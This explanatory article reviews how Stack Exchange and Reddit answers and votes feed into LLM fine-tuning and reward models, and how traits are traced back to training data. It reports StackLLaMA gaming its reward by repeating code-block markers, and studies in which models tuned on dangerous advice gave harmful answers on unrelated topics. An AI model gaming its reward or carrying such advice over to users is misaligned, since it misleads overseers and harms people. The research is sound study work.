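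That ban also excludes any answer containing "I think" or "I'm not sure", but impersonal hedges can survive. One published training example, about whether the Millennium Falcon in *Star Wars* was a one-off, includes the sentence "It's not clear just how much of the ship is stock". The filtered answers therefore probably hedge less than Stack Exchange as a whole, and in a more detached voice, though nobody seems to have counted. Despite the filter, LIMA still generated text about itself, including a claim in one published reply that it had given dogs a sedating drug.

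Anyone repeating this selection today would also need to filter by date. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) found that the use of words typical of language models rose by about 29% on the third of sites where authors revised their own answers least, and did not rise on the third where they revised most. The study could not observe who used a chatbot, and regular contributors also shifted toward these words, perhaps because they picked them up from reading. Either way, a model fine-tuned on recent Stack Exchange answers may learn a chatbot's style from them.

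### What the filters were worth

To test the filters, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples each. ChatGPT then graded the helpfulness of each copy's answers on a scale from 1 to 6. The averages were:

- filtered Stack Exchange: 3.83
- wikiHow: 3.49
- unfiltered Stack Exchange: 3.33

The best and worst models were both trained on Stack Exchange data. How the researchers selected the data mattered more than which of the two sites it came from. This is a problem for any claim that a model behaves as it does because it "trained on Stack Exchange".

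The experiment measured overall quality but not individual traits. It also can't show which filter helped, because the team applied them all together. Longer answers alone might account for some of the gain. The team attributed wikiHow's lower score to its uniform prompts, since every title is a how-to question, but conceded that the two sites differ in other ways.

The grading also included a formatting convention. ChatGPT was instructed to give the top grade, a 6, only to answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. This ruled out excellent answers in plain paragraphs, which would be normal on r/AskHistorians.

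Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange answers from 2,000 to 32,000 left the score roughly unchanged, but adding a few examples of a new kind helped a lot. The full-size LIMA could not reliably hold a conversation until the researchers added 30 dialogues, 20 of them adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads and edited to sound like an assistant. The share of replies they rated excellent then rose from 45% to 76%. Six examples with elaborate formatting similarly enabled the model to write a structured marketing plan, though none of the examples contained one.

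### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Zhou and colleagues explained these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. On this view, the thousand examples trained LIMA to use a style of answering that the base model could already produce, and gave it no new abilities.

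Later work supports the part about style. *From Style to Facts* (2025), one of the few studies here that measured a trait, compared teaching a model a tone with teaching it facts from recent Wikipedia articles. After fine-tuning, an evaluator could identify the intended tone 96.3% of the time, but the model answered only 11% of the factual questions correctly.

There is less support for the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style and format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and sorted their mistakes by type. Errors of style and format fell sharply with 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving as more were added. At 100 examples, the answers looked right at a glance but were still wrong. This is close to overclaiming, since a reader may take a competent layout as a sign of a competent answer, although the study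 did not measure how confident the answers sounded.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the shallow part of what its aligned version had learned. The base model then matched the aligned model on safety and on avoiding toxic language, but fell short on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Truthfulness therefore depends at least partly on more than wording, so a fine-tuning set that changes how sure an assistant sounds may not change how often it is right.

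Part of the dispute comes from loose terms such as "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure that avoids them:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The complexity of a task $T$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model to score at least $\delta$ on the task. The program may contain training examples, small changes to the weights or a prompt, so the measure covers every lightweight way of adapting a model. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

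No procedure can compute the exact minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that worked. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. They also found that a model fresh from pretraining may need megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best score, but that it needs far less after post-training. They measured task performance, not tone, but if a few hundred kilobytes can adapt a model to a task, setting a default tone could plausibly take even less.

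The most recent result is from *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), which used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. A minimal amount of fine-tuning that showed only the form of an answer was enough to teach the model that form. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, then improved its reasoning.

Fine-tuning teaches style faster than it teaches other things, so the amount of forum text in pretraining is a poor guide to an assistant's style. A few hundred well-chosen answers in the fine-tuning data could affect that style more than billions of tokens of pretraining text, provided that the base model has seen enough of the style to produce it.

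### Comparing one source of answers with another

If a small set of examples can determine an assistant's manner, models tuned on different sources should sound different. Wang and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison, fine-tuning a separate copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve public datasets. They tested factual knowledge, reasoning, coding and other skills, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 805 prompts with DaVinci003's. No single dataset gave the best results on every measure. The table shows six of the twelve datasets, with lengths apparently in tokens.

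| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Average answer length | Wins against DaVinci003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | Researchers, from existing language tasks | 31 | 3.2% |
| Alpaca | DaVinci003 | 65 | 21.9% |
| Dolly | People, from scratch | 91 | 13.7% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | OpenAI models, including GPT-4 | 162 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant 1 | People, from scratch | 213 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots, in chats that users shared | 358 | 70.5% |

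Of the twelve datasets, the three with the longest answers gave the three highest win rates, and no other passed 22%. People wrote both Dolly and Open Assistant, yet the two datasets' win rates are far apart, so the length of the answers seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote them. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences correlated closely with the number of unique tokens in an answer. The win rate may therefore reflect the length of answers more than their quality, which it was meant to measure.

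None of the twelve datasets consists of raw forum answers, so this study can't be used to rank forums against the other sources. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) came closer in *LIMIT* by comparing LIMA's open-ended answers with "textbook-style" data, which has short answers to trivia-like questions, reading exercises and similar tasks. They fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on each kind.

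With GPT-4 as judge, the larger model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples beat the one tuned on 56,200 textbook-style examples 60.7% of the time. Models tuned on the textbook-style data did better on standard tests of knowledge and reading comprehension, and tuning on a mixture of the two gave good results on both kinds of evaluation. Most of the GPT-4 comparisons used LIMA's test prompts, which favored LIMA, but the LIMA models still won on prompts from the textbook-style set.

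Jha and colleagues read sample answers and noticed that the LIMA models used more bullet points and more words, but they did not count either. The study makes no other observations about the answers' traits. The researchers also acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favor long, confident answers with bullet points, which resemble its own, so its verdict may have been a judgment of style. Since wikiHow supplied over half of LIMA's answer text, the bullet points are weak evidence about the influence of forums.

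Some datasets named after a forum contain none of its answers. *Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat model trained partly on conversations generated from about 55,000 Quora questions and as many from Stack Overflow. The researchers gave ChatGPT each question as a topic, and it wrote a whole conversation, playing both the user and the assistant. Generating the 111,500 conversations cost about $100. A table in the paper lists the model's training data as "Quora, Stack Overflow, Alpaca", so a reader could easily think that Baize learned from answers people wrote on Quora.

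The Quora questions used to seed Baize's data could not have passed on Quora's answering conventions, because they came from a public dataset that has no answers. In the first version of the data, turns averaged almost the same length in conversations seeded from Quora (35.9 tokens) and Stack Overflow (36.0), although Quora essays and Stack Overflow fixes are seldom similar in length on the real sites. One published conversation starts from a Quora question about a broken app store account. The assistant's reply begins "There are several things you can try" and includes no anecdote or credential.

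Later versions of Baize resembled ChatGPT even more closely. Xu and colleagues replaced the assistant's turns with fuller ChatGPT replies, then had ChatGPT pick the best of four Baize answers to each Quora question and trained on the chosen answers. Asked why the bank Lehman Brothers failed, the first version wrote a paragraph, while the second gave a bulleted list much like ChatGPT's. Xu and colleagues judged the models from such samples and by overall quality, so they did not measure traits either. But given how Baize was trained, its manner almost certainly came from ChatGPT, with the forums supplying only topics.

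### Changing the style while keeping the content

All of these comparisons change several things at once. Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in subject, length, layout and tone, and any of these could explain a difference between models fine-tuned on each. A cleaner test is to rewrite one set of answers in several styles and keep the questions the same.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) built such a set while testing a way to stop harmful behavior in fine-tuning data from spreading to the rest of a model's conduct. They took 18,447 exchanges in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and rewrote the assistant's side in four styles: German, capital letters, Shakespearean English and verse.

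The researchers fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter base model on each version of the training data and measured how often it used the style on new prompts, including some unrelated to risky advice. They used a language detector to identify German, a simple program to identify capitals, and a language model to judge the other two styles. Every style carried over to some degree under every training method, at rates that varied with the style and the method. This measures a trait directly and shows that a style learned on one subject can spread to others.

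The harmful disposition also spread. A comparison model without the team's preventive training misbehaved in 49% of tests on new questions similar to its training questions, and in 41% of tests on other topics. So a model can learn more than tone from example answers. If a forum's answers were recklessly confident about medicine, fine-tuning on them might affect how a model behaves on other topics, though nobody seems to have tested this with real forum answers.

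The four styles are also much easier to detect than a forum convention. A program can spot capital letters without error, but even people find it hard to agree on whether an answer is slightly overconfident. But rewriting one set of correct answers in each site's manner would supply the matched answers that a direct test of the four sites needs.

Researchers would have to check the rewriting carefully, because asking for a new style tends to add new content. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) prompted models, without fine-tuning them, to answer as experts. The answers used more words such as "crucial" and "robust". They also mentioned risks and offered options that the plain answers lacked, which made them less efficient. A rewriter asked for Quora's authoritative voice could likewise add claims, and an experimenter might then attribute the effects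 of those claims to the voice.

### Chat models tuned on old books

Nearly all modern base models were trained on web forums, and many were trained on chatbot output too. Changing the fine-tuning data can't undo that. A few groups have instead trained "vintage" models only on text from before a certain year, which excludes both.

Pretraining on old books changes how a model writes. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) had models continue passages from books from around 1900. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 was less coherent than a modern one but much better at period style.

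The closest thing to an assistant from before the internet is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* says that its developers turned it into a conversation partner without modern chat transcripts or instruction data. The first step fits that description. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they fine-tuned the base model on question-and-answer pairs they had made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works.

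The next two steps introduced more influence from modern AI assistants. The developers gave talkie preference training with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, then fine-tuned it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) includes a sample in which the period manner still comes through. When asked about the etiquette of visiting a lady, talkie begins, "A gentleman should call between the hours of two and six", and continues with more uses of "should" and "must", without hedging or a friendly preamble. A model can evidently learn flat, confident instruction without forums, since etiquette manuals are full of it. But this is only one answer, on a subject made up largely of rules, and it can't show how talkie would respond to a question with an uncertain answer.

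A mishap during talkie's development may be more informative. The website Useful Machines relays a remark by the developers that an earlier version began to speak in listicles after reinforcement learning. Books printed before 1931 are very unlikely to be the source of web-style lists. The most likely source is the modern judge, since training could have amplified even a slight preference for list-like answers. If so, a model trained without forum text picked up a typical assistant habit, which is evidence that the habit comes from preference training rather than forum text. However, the judge itself was presumably trained on plenty of forum text, and the developers' remark includes no counts.

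In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of training because feedback from a modern model brings in modern habits of language and behavior. For their own model, TypewriterLM, they made a 1,000-example historical counterpart to LIMA. Each answer may use only words from a source passage printed before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote the questions, and people reviewed them.

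Luo and colleagues also made 30 longer dialogues for a second version of the set. Half come from catechisms and from literary exchanges by authors such as Dickens. The other half come from British parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864. In these, the assistant's lines come word for word from the speeches, so it answers as a Victorian politician answered an opponent. The researchers tested the resulting models on general benchmarks and on whether they knew of events after 1913, but did not measure how the models hedge, sympathize or advise.

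The models needed for such a test already exist. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers also released a second base model, with the same architecture and amount of training computation as talkie, for controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models. Researchers could fine-tune both on the same etiquette manuals, leave out the lessons from Claude, and count hedges and sympathetic openings in the answers. Any difference would reflect everything that changed in writing after 1930, including forums. But a habit equally common in both models could not have come from forums.

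## Using upvotes as a training signal

LIMA used votes to choose which answers a model would imitate. Votes also show which answers users liked less, and preference training requires such comparisons. Stack Exchange and Reddit hold millions of them, which were freely available until recently, so in the early 2020s researchers began to train reward models on votes. These models give high scores to the kinds of answers a site's users upvoted. An assistant trained against one could pick up the site's conventions without copying any forum answers.

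### Turning votes into pairs and pairs into a score

A reward model learns to score answers from pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. Most developers connect the scores to the labels with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that people prefer A to B. Only the difference between the scores matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. The training loss for each pair, as Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, write it, is

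$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

A pair of answers adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the one labeled better 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training therefore adjusts the scores until their order mostly agrees with the labels.

The formula needs a winner and a loser, so somebody has to decide when one vote total beats another. Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave each Stack Exchange answer the score

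$$s = \text{round}(\log_2(1 + u)) + a$$

where $u$ is the answer's vote total and $a$ is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with a negative total got −1.

An answer's score is the base-2 logarithm of one more than its vote count, rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the answer was accepted. An accepted answer with 15 votes scores 5 (4 for the votes and 1 for acceptance), the same as an unaccepted answer with 31 votes. Because of rounding, the accepted answer ties with any unaccepted answer that has 22 to 44 votes and scores lower than one with 45. The team paired only answers with different scores, so no model trained on comparisons between tied answers.

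Taking the logarithm of the votes doesn't change which answer ranks higher, but the rounding and the bonus can. Rounding gives many answers with similar votes the same score, which removes the comparison between them. The bonus for acceptance counts about as much as doubling an answer's votes. On Stack Overflow, acceptance earns an answerer only as much reputation as one and a half upvotes, so on popular questions the formula gives the asker's choice far more weight than the site does.

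This probably favors fast answers, because Matthews found that acceptance is closely tied to timing, and early answers have longer to collect votes. The formula has no term for when an answer appeared.

### Allowing for early replies

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), built from Reddit posts made before 2023, accounts for timing. Suppose the tenant with the nail holes gets one reply at 9 a.m. that ends up with 40 points and another at noon that ends up with 90. The dataset includes this pair and labels the noon reply as better, because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, the dataset would leave the pair out, since the morning reply's three extra hours might explain its lead.

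SHP contains 385,000 such pairs from 18 subreddits, including r/legaladvice. Its creators wanted subreddits where users value replies for being helpful and replies rest on something more objective than personal experience. Each post needed a score of at least 10, and each reply at least one upvote. Three subreddits, on engineering, cooking and baking, supply 42% of the pairs, while the strictly moderated r/AskHistorians supplies less than 1%.

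The correction can't remove every effect of popularity. Reddit shows scores publicly, and the dataset's documentation warns that a high score attracts more votes, so a reply that gets ahead by luck may stay ahead. The correction could also introduce its own bias, though this is a guess based on the design. The later reply is the preferred one in every pair, so a reward model could learn to reward whatever is typical of late replies, such as extra length or rebuttals of earlier comments.

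A model trained on all of SHP can pick the higher-scoring reply about 72% of the time, with results from 65% to 80% on individual subreddits. But according to the documentation, a model trained on votes from one subreddit will do poorly on an unrelated one, as with cooking and cars.

### What changes when the model knows the subreddit

If users of different subreddits upvote different kinds of answers, a reward model trained on all the subreddits at once learns a blend of their users' preferences. To separate these preferences, Kumar, Park and colleagues (*ComPO*, 2024) put the subreddit's name in front of each question. They collected about 1.4 million pairs of answers from 187 subreddits, using SHP's timing rule and requiring the preferred answer to have at least twice as many votes as the other.

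They first trained reward models with and without the names, then trained assistants based on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) for the assistants, which trains a model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 then judged which of two replies would get more upvotes in a given subreddit.

| Subject of the subreddits | Reward model accuracy, without names | Reward model accuracy, with names | Assistant with names beats assistant without | Wrong name beats right name |
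|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Adding the subreddit's name helped everywhere, and replacing it with the name of a random subreddit on the same subject made the replies worse. This is evidence that communities reward different answers, but the effects are modest, especially in the reward models. This may be partly because questions often reveal which community they come from. Kumar and colleagues found that adding the name helped less when a program could guess the subreddit from the question alone.

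In a smaller test across eight subreddits, people also preferred the assistant trained with names, choosing its replies 46.5% of the time and the other assistant's 37.1% of the time. The rest were ties. The gap was widest on r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, and results were mixed on the history boards. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, and over 40% of them were new to the subreddit they were judging.

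Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the winning replies, with the subreddit's name attached, produced no clear benefit. The names helped only after preference training, so in this experiment the model learned what each community liked mainly from comparing winning replies with losing ones. However, the judges were estimating popularity, and nobody measured whether the replies became blunter, warmer or more confident.

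### Preference model pretraining

Askell and colleagues collected vote pairs because good human comparisons are expensive. They hoped that a reward model, which they called a preference model, would need fewer of these comparisons if it were first trained on the free vote pairs. They added a stage, called preference model pretraining, between ordinary pretraining and training on the comparisons of interest.

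The practice data came from three sites:

- 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, ranked by the formula above;
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ranked by votes with no correction for time;
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism, with the repaired version labeled as better.

The Reddit pairs came from a hand-picked list of subreddits, ranging from r/AskHistorians to r/Showerthoughts. The team left out r/AmItheAsshole because it overlapped with one of their tests.

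They then trained the models on small sets of comparisons about summaries, common sense and ethics. With 500 pairs, earlier training on data from all three sites significantly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters. The gain shrank with 5,000 pairs, and smaller models did not appear to benefit. Each site's data helped on a variety of tests, even though the Wikipedia data involve neither votes nor answers to questions. Some of the gain must therefore come from general practice at telling better text from worse, and that part is weak evidence about forum conventions.

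The models did better when Askell and colleagues discarded the rankings. The researchers attached the word "GOOD" or "BAD" to each answer and trained the model to score the correct tag higher, instead of training it to score answer A above answer B. This raised accuracy by an average of 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suspected that a detailed ranking learned from votes often conflicts with the ranking needed later, so the model has to unlearn it. In a test with made-up symbols, models learned a new ranking more slowly the more it differed from their old one. Beyond a certain point, they did worse than models with no practice.

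If that explanation is right, later training on other people's rankings may partly erase the preferences a model learned from forum votes. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they can't show which preferences would remain.

Training on comparisons alone also transferred poorly. Training worked much better when the model also had to predict the winning text. Askell and colleagues hypothesized that a model trained only to compare picks up "trivial" features, such as length and how often certain tokens appear. Later experiments with Stack Exchange votes found both problems.

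### Code blocks and long answers

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released StackLLaMA, a LLaMA model trained on Stack Exchange data at every step after pretraining. Its developers reused Askell and colleagues' scoring formula. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, they fine-tuned the model on the site's answers, trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of answers ranked by votes, and then used reinforcement learning to push the model toward answers with higher rewards. They took at most ten pairs from any question so that questions with dozens of answers would not dominate.

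According to *StackLlama*, the post that introduced the model of the same name, the reward sometimes jumped suddenly during training when the output was mostly repetitions of the marks that open and close a block of code. The reward model had learned that answers with code blocks usually rank higher. These jumps were fairly rare, and a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model normally prevented them.

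It is still an unusually clear case of a site's convention reaching a model through votes. Programmers on Stack Overflow value code because they can run it, but the reward model could not run it, so it rewarded text that looked like code.

Training on upvotes can also make a model's answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers in which the longer answer was preferred 59.6% of the time. They then had a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA write eight answers to each question and found an average correlation of 0.55 between length and reward. Reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 203 to 257 tokens.

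To find out how much of the improvement in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. About 53% of the gain remained, so slightly less than half had come from writing longer answers. That share might have been larger if the model's answers had not already been close to the length limit before training.

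They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for approaching 250 tokens. In comparisons judged by OpenAI models, the resulting assistant beat the fine-tuned model 59% of the time, while the assistant trained with the vote-based reward model beat it 58% of the time. By this measure, a reward model trained on 100,000 vote pairs was no better than a rule based on length, although the judges may have been biased toward long answers.

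Votes did contain information besides length. The researchers removed pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The correlation between length and reward fell to −0.09, and the reward model's accuracy at predicting votes dropped from 70% to 61.9%. But the assistant trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, well below its starting length, and the judges preferred these shorter answers to the standard assistant's 57% of the time, which a bias toward length can't explain.

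Long answers are poor evidence of forum influence, because of the three data sources Singhal and colleagues tested, Stack Exchange votes produced the reward model least tied to length. For comparisons from human annotators, collected for OpenAI's web-browsing model WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained among answers of similar length. For synthetic comparisons, the figures were 0.67 and 27%.

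### What a vote leaves out

A training pair reduces readers' opinions of two answers to one label. Suppose a tenant asks about a deposit, and the reply "watch the money show up" gets 90 upvotes while a reply citing the deposit statute gets 30. Some voters may have checked the law, while others may have enjoyed the joke, remembered a bad landlord, or upvoted the first plausible reply they saw. The label is the same whatever their reasons, and readers who doubted the answer but weren't sure probably didn't vote.

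According to SHP's documentation, the preferred reply is not necessarily the more factual one, and most replies cite no sources. A confident but wrong reply that convinces readers therefore gets the same label as a correct one. Training on votes could plausibly teach models to overclaim in this way, but none of the experiments above measured how confident the resulting models sounded.

Votes also compare only answers that people chose to post. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a 220-million-parameter reward model on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, then tested how well it ranked a question's real answers above some 40 answers to related but different questions. On a scale where 100 means that a real answer always came first, it scored 31. Few people post an answer that belongs to a different question,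 so the votes had given the model almost no examples of such answers to learn from. Adding these mismatched answers to the training data raised the score to 64.

The same vote-only model gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. Rosset and colleagues also tested how often various reward models agreed with the annotators' choices in the WebGPT data:

| Method | Agreement with annotators |
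|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on Stack Exchange votes | 51.1% |
| StackLLaMA's reward model | 56.1% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 56.7% |
| Open Assistant's reward model, trained partly on WebGPT data | 76.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last model had an advantage because it had trained on comparisons of this kind, but the two vote-trained models had learned remarkably little that helped predict the annotators' choices. Both were small, and a larger model might learn more from the same votes. Even so, forum voters may not like the same traits that hired raters do.

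Upvotes can also become outdated. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that preferences shift over time and with context, which is a problem for labels that developers collect once and reuse. A 2012 upvote for the best way to do something in a programming language still counts in the data after the language has changed.

### What developers use now

Forum votes no longer appear to be a major source of rankings for leading assistants, though commercial developers publish too little to rule them out. The Bradley-Terry formula is still in use. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, list InstructGPT, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Meta's Llama 3 among the projects that used it, and *VRM* (2026) describes it as a typical choice. But in HH-RLHF and InstructGPT, people compared answers written by models. These comparisons cover the kind of text the reward model will have to score, and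 the developer can tell the raters what to look for.

Recent public vote data has also become harder to get. The Reddit collection that Kumar and colleagues used dates from April 2023, and they describe it as the last licensed one available to the public. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, the successor to SHP, has over a million examples from Reddit and Stack Exchange, but Stack Overflow now receives very few new questions.

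Language models now supply many of the comparisons. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models come to favor harmful answers, used Claude Opus 4.8 to generate its 800 test pairs. Models also judge answers, and they tend to prefer long answers and whichever answer comes first, according to Stack Overflow's *who watches the watchers llm on llm evaluations* (2025).

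"Arena" sites also collect votes, showing visitors answers from two models and asking which they prefer. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared general arena votes with two other collections of human feedback and found that arena voters did not seem to favor polite answers, while contributors to the other two did. Whether an assistant learns to be polite may therefore depend on whose rankings its developer uses. *WildReward* (2026) instead learns reward models from people's interactions outside such staged comparisons.

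Forum votes still help to decide what some models read, as in OLMo 2's mid-training.

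## Methods for tracing a trait to its training data

StackLLaMA's repeated code-block marks were easy to trace because its reward model was trained only on Stack Exchange votes. A typical assistant is trained on thousands of sources, many of which could produce the same habit. The surest way to find out whether a source matters is to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions. But training a large model even once is expensive, so researchers usually rely on data attribution, which uses an existing model to estimate the effect of its training examples.

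### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Suppose an assistant's reply to the tenant with the nail holes begins "I'm sorry, that sounds frustrating", and researchers want to know which documents made that sentence likely. For each training document $x$, they would compute

$$I(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

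Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $f$ is the log-probability of the sentence. The calculation has three ingredients:

- $\nabla_\theta f$, the gradient of $f$, lists how fast the sentence's log-probability rises as each weight increases.
- $\nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$ lists how fast the loss on the document rises as each weight increases. Training on the document moves the weights the opposite way.
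- $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the training data as a whole curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks any change that would spoil the model's predictions on other documents.

Giving the document's loss slightly more weight in training shifts the best values of $\theta$ in proportion to $-H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L$. Multiplying that shift by $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the change in the sentence's log-probability. A positive score means more weight on the document would make the sentence more likely.

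Suppose a model has only one weight. As the weight increases, the sentence's log-probability rises at a rate of 2, while the loss on a Reddit reply falls at a rate of 3. If the curvature is 12, the reply's influence is $-2 \times \frac{1}{12} \times (-3) = 0.5$. If the rest of the training data constrained the weight more tightly, so that the curvature were 60, the influence would be only 0.1.

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the model's layers as independent and leaves out the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate each word to earlier ones. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) report in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that even with this approximation, ranking a full pretraining set for a single question takes about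 as much computation as pretraining. They therefore sampled 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, and ranked them for 80 main questions at once.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied influence tracing to the entire 160-billion-token pretraining set of a model with 8 billion parameters. They compressed each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and stored the results in 87 terabytes. Tracing a new question then requires only comparing its gradient with the stored ones.

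To check the rankings, Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on a highly ranked passage and measured how much more likely a given fact became. The passages their method chose raised the probability over 2.5 times as much as passages from a standard keyword search, but the keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. So a search of the training data for "that sounds frustrating" might find hundreds of replies and still miss the text that most influenced an assistant to use the phrase.

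The rankings also contain noise. When the model correctly supplied "Detroit" to complete a sentence about where Cadillac was founded, the top-ranked passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

### Stack Exchange's influence on mathematics answers

Ruis and colleagues provide some of the most specific evidence about a forum's influence on a model's answers. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 80 questions for each. Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half required simple mathematics. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations.

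The researchers then counted how many of the 50 most influential passages for each question came from each source. The table shows how many times more often a source appeared among these passages than it would in a random sample of the training data.

| Questions | Source | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stack Exchange | 50 | 62 |
| Mathematics | Math and trivia collections | 24 | 21 |
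| Facts | Math and trivia collections | 27 | 16 |
| Facts | Wikipedia | 5 | 6 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a factor of ten for Stack Exchange, probably because it covers more of the ranking, and each source's share gets closer to normal as more passages are included. A factor of 62 also implies that Stack Exchange made up at most 1.6% of the sampled text, since no source can supply more than 100% of the top passages, so a small source can evidently have a disproportionate influence.

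Stack Exchange was similarly over-represented among the passages with the most negative influence, which made the models' answers less likely. It was also over-represented for control questions that looked like mathematics but needed none, such as one that states a line's slope and then asks for it. Its over-representation therefore doesn't show that it made the models better at mathematics. Part of the effect may come from the layout of Stack Exchange posts, with their formulas and code.

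The influential passages often showed a method. For the larger model, passages that explained in code or formulas how to calculate a slope appeared among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. A convention of tone could spread in a similar way, with each sympathetic reply in the training data making sympathetic answers slightly more likely across many questions. But Ruis and colleagues did not study tone, and they left out the fine-tuning data.

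### Do influence scores predict what retraining does?

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested influence scores by removing data and retraining. They studied emergent misalignment, in which harmful behavior spreads from one subject to others, as O'Brien and colleagues also observed. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The resulting model gave harmful answers to varied test questions about 45% of the time.

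Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each result came from 12 training runs, so the differences are unlikely to be luck. The scores therefore predict something about the examples' causal effect, although a model trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned.

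The influential examples differed between models. When the examples were ranked by influence, the rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for career and education advice. So even a strong result for Cohere's models may not apply to Claude or ChatGPT.

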